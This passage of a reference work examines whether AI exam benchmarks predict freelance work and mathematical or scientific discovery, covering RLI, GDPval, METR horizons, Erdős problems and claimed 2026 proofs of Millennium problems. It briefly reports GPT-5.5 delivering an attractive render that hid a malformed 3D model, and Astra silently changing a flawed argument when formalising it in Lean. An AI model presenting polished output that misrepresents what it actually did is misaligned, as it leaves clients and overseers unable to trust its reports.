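The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking on Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

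Better models explain only part of the rise in scores up to July, because the test conditions also improved. The original budget was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each model could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs. The Center also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising the work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

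To separate the two causes, someone would have to test an old model under the new conditions. The closest comparison in the July results is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same agent software. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Fable 5 had three times the budget.

Small gaps on this test mean very little. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but for a score of 21% on 240 projects it is about five percentage points either way. October's top three completed 51, 50 and 43 projects, so we can't tell which was best. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 in November, a lead far too large to be luck.

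Welingelichte Kringen also reports the Center for AI Safety's statement that the score doubles every three months. That fits the average growth rate since October 2025, but the increase was uneven. The best score rose by about a third between July and October, then almost doubled by 10 November. The article notes that a percentage can't exceed 100, so the doubling has to stop soon. It adds that the 41% result doesn't apply to all remote work, since the test excludes client conversations and jobs that last for months.

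### Exam scores and project scores over the same year

The table shows the best RLI scores beside the best exam scores from about the same time. The FrontierMath column uses the estimates given earlier in this reference, which correct the old version's scores for faulty problems.

| Period | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | HLE | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | about 21% | about 25%, no tools | 2.5% |
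| Early 2026 | about 61% | 48.4%, no tools | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 88% | 64.7%, with tools | 15.8% |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | 98% | 60.6%, HLE-Diamond | 21.3% |
| Nov 2026 | no new score | 80.2%, HLE-Diamond | 41.3% |

All three columns rise, but newer models are better at almost everything, so this is weak evidence that exam scores predict performance at work. The table does refute the claim that models were improving only at exams. An exam score is also a misleading estimate of the share of work a model can do. In early 2026, the best model could solve about 61% of the sound Tier 4 problems, while the best RLI result was about 4%.

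The RLI could be a harder test of the same ability. If so, under the logistic curve from item response theory, scores would rise first on the easier test and later on the RLI, so a high FrontierMath score would be an early sign that RLI scores were about to rise. Scores from the past year fit this pattern. From October to November 2026, the best scores on HLE-Diamond and the RLI rose by almost the same amount, just under one unit each on the scale used earlier for ability minus difficulty. But this is a single jump by one model, and Anthropic may have raised the two scores separately by training Fable 5.2 on both academic questions and office work.

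A fairer test is to compare models from about the same time. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, its FrontierMath scores were among the best, and it had the highest HLE score of the seven models tested in HLE-Verified. On the RLI, it completed three projects, a score of 1.25%. Claude Opus 4.5, which was ten points behind it on HLE, completed nine. With so few projects completed, the difference could easily be due to luck, but these results don't show that the model with the higher HLE score was better at freelance work.

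Comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 is more informative because both models complete a fair number of projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
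| FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| HLE, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 65% | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 17.9% |

Astra leads on one exam and Fable 5.1 on the other, but the two models tie on Epoch AI's tasks and are too close to separate on the RLI. For these two models, at least, the exam scores wouldn't have helped an employer choose.

The table also shows how much the scoring rule affects a result. Epoch AI's tasks give partial credit, whereas an RLI project passes or fails as a whole. If a project had four requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all four in only 18% of projects. The 65% on Epoch AI's tasks and the scores of around 20% on the RLI could therefore reflect much the same ability. At launch, OpenAI described Astra as handling "the most demanding professional work". That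 may be true of many single tasks, but Astra failed nearly four in five of the RLI's complete projects.

### GDPval and METR's time horizon

Models looked much more capable on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, than on the RLI. GDPval uses tasks that are common to many professions, and experts from the relevant industries judge the results. Mazeika and colleagues describe its 2025 results as close to human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administration. The best agent scored 2.5% on the RLI at around the same time.

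Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes the difference between GDPval and RLI results to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval's tasks are closer to what language models do well, while much of the RLI involves drawings, video and 3D models. GDPval also tests parts of a job. A model that can write a good report may save an employee a lot of time even if it couldn't complete the project the report belongs to. Mazeika and colleagues see GDPval as evidence that AI can assist workers, rather than replace them on a whole project.

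METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and few employers would accept that failure rate without checking all of the model's work.

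The best models have reached the limit of this test too. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" in 2026, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks so long that a model fails about half of them. Without these, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data.

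A time horizon measured on one type of task can be a very poor predictor of performance on another. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, at about 12 hours of human work. That is slightly longer than the median project in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of freelance work. If the horizon applied to freelance work, Opus 4.6 should have completed roughly half of the RLI projects, but it completed only 4.2%.

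The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional and found that the models' success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. The models still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. The Center still considers time horizons accurate in specific fields such as coding.

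### Do intelligence tests predict usefulness?

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that tests of intelligence predict practical usefulness so poorly that developers should stop using them as a guide. Their evidence is two charts. One compares models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between answers from different models. The other shows scores on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science quiz; a test of extracting items from text; and StackUnseen, a set of programming questions. A model that does better on ARC-AGI doesn't always do better on these.

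The data are too weak to support the conclusion. Two benchmarks with the typical correlation that Epoch AI found would rank two models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time, so a benchmark can be a fairly good predictor even if a chart shows many reversals. None of the comparison tests involves a paid job. LMArena measures which answers people like, and OpenBookQA is itself an exam. The charts also don't include HLE or FrontierMath.

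Dhar and colleagues make a better case for generality as the goal that should replace intelligence. They define it as a model's average success over the whole range of tasks it might face, without assuming that a hidden quality called intelligence causes the success. The RLI comes fairly close to measuring this, with freelance projects as the range of tasks.

They add that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones. They propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely the successes are spread, with a narrower spread meaning a more general model. This measure of generality is misleading on its own. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond it is eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. The result also depends on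 how we measure difficulty. If we use the hours a professional needs, the RLI successes are scattered across the whole range, but another measure might show a clear pattern.

### What happens when people use the models at work

In workplaces, people can correct a model's mistakes, so results should look better than when an agent works alone. In a study of 802 software developers (He and colleagues, 2026), merged output, which is code accepted into a project's main version, about doubled. That code had at least passed the project's own process for accepting changes.

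AI can help people write much more code without a comparable increase in finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, a figure chosen only for illustration. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and speeds up nothing else, the whole process becomes about 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30% increase that Demirer and colleagues found. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. Either way, a model could become much better at coding without much effect on the number of products.

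These figures measure the effect of using AI compared with not using it. To test whether exam scores predict usefulness at work, researchers would have to give similar employees models with different scores and compare the employees' output.

### Why work lags behind exam scores

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmarks tend to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. The first two reasons clearly apply to HLE and FrontierMath.

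Unclear goals and missing context, two other common explanations, can't account for most of the failures on the RLI. The professionals who had done each project supplied the brief and the files, so the models had enough information to complete it. The gap should be even wider in an ordinary job, where a manager may not know exactly what they want or may forget to mention something important.

Models have trouble recognising when they lack information. HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices missing information and asks a useful question. In October, Scale Labs listed Astra at 65.3% and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, at 79.7%. It also listed three models above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks from public repositories. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, but models clearly had more room to improve at asking questions than at solving these programming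 tasks.

Even a complete brief leaves out some of the standards the work must meet. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading projects against detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every point and still fall short of professional quality, so they asked evaluators to judge the work as a whole. FrontierMath avoids this problem because it grades only the final answer.

At least in the early RLI results, agents seem to have failed more because they couldn't check and correct their own work, particularly when this meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game, than because the projects were long. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a critic in the July setup improved the results, which supports this explanation. Mistakes can accumulate over a long project, but the shorter RLI projects weren't easier for the models.

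Clients also have to check the work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. Companies that use AI to check AI's work could easily make the same mistake.

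Paying for failed attempts can cancel out the savings from using a model. If every attempt had cost Fable 5's full budget of $150, a client would have spent about $950 per acceptable result in July, compared with an average human price of $633. The $950 excludes the cost of checking which results were acceptable, but it is an upper limit on the cost of the attempts themselves, because many cost less than the budget. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per acceptable result.

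Slow adoption is often mentioned alongside these problems, but it is a different type of explanation because a company may avoid a capable model for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities, such as contracts, data rules or habit. If a model that could do all bookkeeping came out tomorrow, that month's employment statistics would hardly change. Adoption can also change the work itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Those hours show what clients were willing to pay people for, but not how many of the projects a model could have completed on its own.

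## Do high scores predict scientific discovery?

A researcher has to decide what is worth finding out, whereas a client who hires a freelancer already knows roughly what they want. The researcher may spend years on a question whose answer turns out to be dull or too hard to find. Most research projects involve choosing a question, finding an approach, carrying it out, checking the result and judging its value.

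A FrontierMath problem mainly tests whether a model can find an approach and carry it out. In the sample problem about prime numbers, the author had already chosen the question, made sure it had exactly one answer and judged it hard enough to include. Checking the work helps, but a model that skips this step and is right by luck gets the same score. Many HLE questions test even less. The one about the hummingbird's tendons, for example, only requires finding the right book.

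Some mathematicians find that the steps missing from exam problems are the hard ones. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a bigger one) than to prove them. Anyone working on an exam problem also knows that somebody has already solved it, which is a good reason to keep trying.

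The case that exam scores predict discovery is strongest in mathematics, because during 2026 models went from solving exam problems to solving problems nobody had solved.

### The first solution to an open problem

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's separate set of unsolved problems. Each problem asks for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test, so that a program can check the solutions. When Epoch AI evaluated GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the model set a record of 38% on Tier 4 but solved none of the open problems.

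Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then got a solution from the same model to a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician behind the problem, confirmed the solution and planned to write it up for publication. The model's construction raised the known lower bound on a certain quantity. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a computer-checked version of the result, notes that the new bound gives a sharp formula when combined with an upper bound that Brian and Larson had already proved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* gives the problem's rating as "Moderately Interesting".

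Other models could solve it too. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in one of four. Models from three companies reached this level at about the same time, as we would expect from their rising exam scores. But none solved it every time, so a model can easily fail in a single run on a problem it is able to solve.

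### First Proof

The First Proof project tests models on problems that fall between exam questions and open problems. Its organisers, a team of mathematicians, collect questions that came up in other mathematicians' research. The contributors have solved these questions but never published the proofs, so no model can have read them. Models must write full proofs, which experts grade.

In the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They passed a proof if any flaws were minor and easy to fix, a common standard at mathematics journals. Scientific American reports that the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven right, depending on how strictly one judges the borderline cases. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The winning system used the same ChatGPT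 model but could also use models from other companies when it got stuck.

GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath in the same month. Its First Proof result of four or five correct answers out of ten looks much worse, but ten problems are too few to measure a success rate well. A true rate anywhere from about 20% to 75% could plausibly produce that result.

The graders' observations are more informative than the totals. The models found obscure references and were good at trying familiar techniques in new settings. In one case, a model completed a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The models also produced a lot of rubbish, which experts had to separate from the good proofs.

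### Two of 68 Erdős problems

Neither test shows how often a model succeeds on important open problems, and AI companies mostly announce the problems their models solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published ten new results. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but the company didn't say how many.

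Epoch AI created FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. In August 2026, 652 were unsolved. Bloom picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult, including only those whose solution would earn a human a paper in a high-level journal.

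A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

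Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more. One of them, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

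The repeated attempts also show that Astra's chance of success varied by problem, so the 3% doesn't apply to each one. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It never solved 63 problems, including 56 that Epoch AI tried two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. Spending more helped with a few problems between these extremes, but the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total.

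### How Astra could score 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on open problems

Most of the gap comes from how the problems were chosen. Every Tier 4 problem had an author who could solve it, whereas neither mathematicians nor AI had solved the Erdős problems, most of which mathematicians had tried for decades. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre before August, and none of those could be on the list. Excluding questions that AI could already answer also lowered HLE's first scores.

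Scores on open problems therefore depend heavily on who chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%, nearly the same rate as Astra's. But many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by then were obscure and needed only a small change to a known technique, so the two percentages are weak evidence of which system was better.

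Lean also makes the Erdős test harder. A written proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but if the theorem isn't in Lean's library, the model has to prove it too. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about unit distances. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. Astra may have found arguments for other problems on the list that it couldn't formalise in time, so the 3% figure could understate its mathematical ability.

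The budget doesn't explain the gap, because the million tokens allowed per FrontierMath problem would cost at most $50 at Astra's list price, compared with $300 for an Erdős problem.

The two sets of scores are fairly consistent. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and solved two of the 68 Erdős problems. On the logistic curve from item response theory, with a slope of 1, that makes the Erdős set about seven units harder than Tier 4. Given their Tier 4 scores, GPT-5.6 Sol (83.0%) should then solve an average of about a quarter of one Erdős problem, and Claude Fable 5.1 (87.8%) about a third of one. Both solved none, as expected. The Tier 4 scores therefore correctly predicted which model would do best on the open problems, but nobody could have worked out from Astra's 97.6% alone whether it would solve two of them or fifty.

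The 3% figure soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. That is 25%, though not under the benchmark's fixed budget.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its most famous result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the flow can break down in finite time. In the solution, a vortex gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, while a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

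Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model behind the proof "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Astra had missed only about one problem on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so the benchmark had little room left to measure such an improvement just as the discoveries became important.

The effort was also on a very different scale from an exam. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI says its agents took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem. At Astra's list price, those tokens would cost $6.5 million, more than 20,000 times the budget for an Erdős problem. OpenAI also says it began the work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. If the rumours helped persuade it that the problem was within reach, it had a hint that comes with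 every exam problem but is unusual for open problems.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were close to a rival proof, and OpenAI's announcement led to a dispute over credit and unpublished work. Experts had also begun to take seriously the idea that such equations might break down, a change that Quanta Magazine traces to a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo on the related Euler equations.

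### What Lean confirmed about the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, and the Lean version passed the checker. The day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page written proof (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two versions don't match. They illustrate the problem with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Astra used the correct factorisation,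 (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean accepted the proof, which showed that the theorem was true, but the original argument was still wrong.

Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes work, though nobody has shown the written proof to be wrong. In one lemma, the paper gets a bound by controlling four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker bound. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

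Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen considers the Lean code an accurate solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the same solution as the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters most to people who want to learn from the proof, because the computer hasn't checked the version they can read.

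The Clay Institute's verdict will take longer. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand further scrutiny. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. This estimate is rough because some of the results are partial and OpenAI published only those it judged significant.

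OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

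Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been withdrawn, but more may contain errors because people hadn't checked them all. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but didn't endorse the findings. Finding all the errors will probably take years, because few people are able to review each paper and they have other work.

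A correct proof may also be less original than it looks. After OpenAI's ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had at first said that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other results of late 2026

Three weeks after the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. They said they didn't claim to fully understand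 the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid.

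Someone still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted on 25 November that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked it. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released.

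The table shows how far outsiders had confirmed the main results by late November 2026.

| Result | Announced | Computer check | Check by outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraph problem | March | new bound checked in Lean | confirmed by the problem's author |
| First Proof, round two | June | none | referees passed six or seven of the best system's ten proofs |
| Five Erdős problems | September | passed | Bloom wrote informal explanations |
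| Navier–Stokes, with a force | September | passed | written proof differs from the Lean code |
| 722 manuscripts | October | many, but not all | mostly unreviewed; three withdrawn |
| Yang–Mills, first half | October | passed | five physicists satisfied with the Lean statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | passed several checkers | no outside report on the statement |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | November | incomplete | none |

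Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. FrontierMath scores had been public throughout, so either the scores are a poor guide to when a discovery will come, or people were too reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

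### Which steps did the models do?

In these successes, people still did some steps of the research. This table compares a Tier 4 problem with an Erdős problem and the Riemann proof.

| Step | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | problem's author | Erdős, then Bloom | Riemann, in 1859 |
| Finding an approach | model | model | Alpöge, with key steps from Claude |
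| Carrying it out | model | model | Claude and Alpöge |
| Checking | answer key | Lean | Lean |
| Judging its worth | not tested | Bloom, in advance | mathematicians, still at work |

Alpöge says he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis by steering the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So Claude did much more than routine calculation, but the proof isn't evidence that Claude could have started from the question alone.

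In the Erdős test, Astra started with only the question and had nobody to guide it. Its two solutions are therefore better evidence of independent ability than the Riemann proof, even though the problems are far less famous.

No model chose the question in any of these cases. This may not mean that models can't, since people asked them to solve famous problems. But a test made up of such problems can't show whether a model would recognise a good question, however many it solves. The best results came from fields where people had already written long lists of precise questions, which may not be a coincidence.

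People also disagree about how much originality the solutions needed. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof built on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He thinks that with ten people like Balaban, mathematicians would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In that case, they may have been short of labour, which AI can supply in enormous quantities. In July 2026, Epoch AI likewise judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory from scratch would be a significant further step.

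Applying a known technique can still be a real discovery. Quanta Magazine reports that the unit distance solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Plenty of admired human work was done the same way. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The Riemann proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains either.

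### Biology and AI research

There is less evidence from other sciences, and it is less favorable. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

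The two accounts are compatible, because "helped to discover" allows for a great deal of earlier human work. But if the group is right, people had chosen the system and gathered much of the evidence before Claude contributed. We would need to know what Claude was told and what it added before counting this as an example of exam ability carrying over to biology.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome.

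Two papers are a small sample. Agents that succeeded half the time would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. Researchers may also judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly. Still, the study separates the ability to carry out research from the quality of the results, while an exam score combines them. The agents could carry out the work, but the people best placed to judge it didn't think the results were good enough.

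Astra's tiny gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on LifeSciBench was typical of its results in biology and chemistry. The table uses the figures OpenAI published at Astra's launch. The last column converts each gain into units of ability, again with a slope of 1.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
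| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 0.2 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | 0.1 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | less than 0.1 |

Scores on different tests rise at different rates as models improve, so the exact gains aren't comparable, but a difference of ten times or more is hard to explain that way. Someone who had seen only the FrontierMath score would have expected Astra to be much better at biology than Sol. Terminal-Bench Science is the exception among the science tests, and a model can do its tasks by typing commands into a computer.

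### Why mathematics may be a special case

A proof is either valid or invalid, and a computer can check which for very little money. TechSpot points out that this helps in training as well as in testing. A model can attempt a problem many times, and the developer can reward the attempts that pass. Such a reward signal is much harder to build for questions without a clear right answer.

Easy checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving an important Erdős problem at roughly $10,000, based on Astra's 3% success rate and $300 per attempt. If each attempt instead required a month in a laboratory and $5,000 of materials, one success would take a team with one bench nearly three years and cost $170,000 on average. The team would also have to work out which result was the success, because experiments can appear to work when they haven't.

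Most AI research, like mathematics, needs no laboratory, yet Kirgis and colleagues were still dissatisfied with the agents in their study. Low-cost experiments aren't enough if nobody can write a program that recognises a good result. In the Erdős test, Bloom had decided in advance that any solution would be interesting, so Lean only had to check whether the proof was valid. Researchers can rarely judge the value of a result in advance when the question is open-ended.

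On the other hand, Understanding AI suggests that solving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical optimisation used to make AI models more capable, in which case AI progress could speed up. It also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The results so far fit either view. A good way to test them would be an equivalent of FrontierMath Erdős for laboratory science that fixes the questions, budget and judges in advance and counts every failure.
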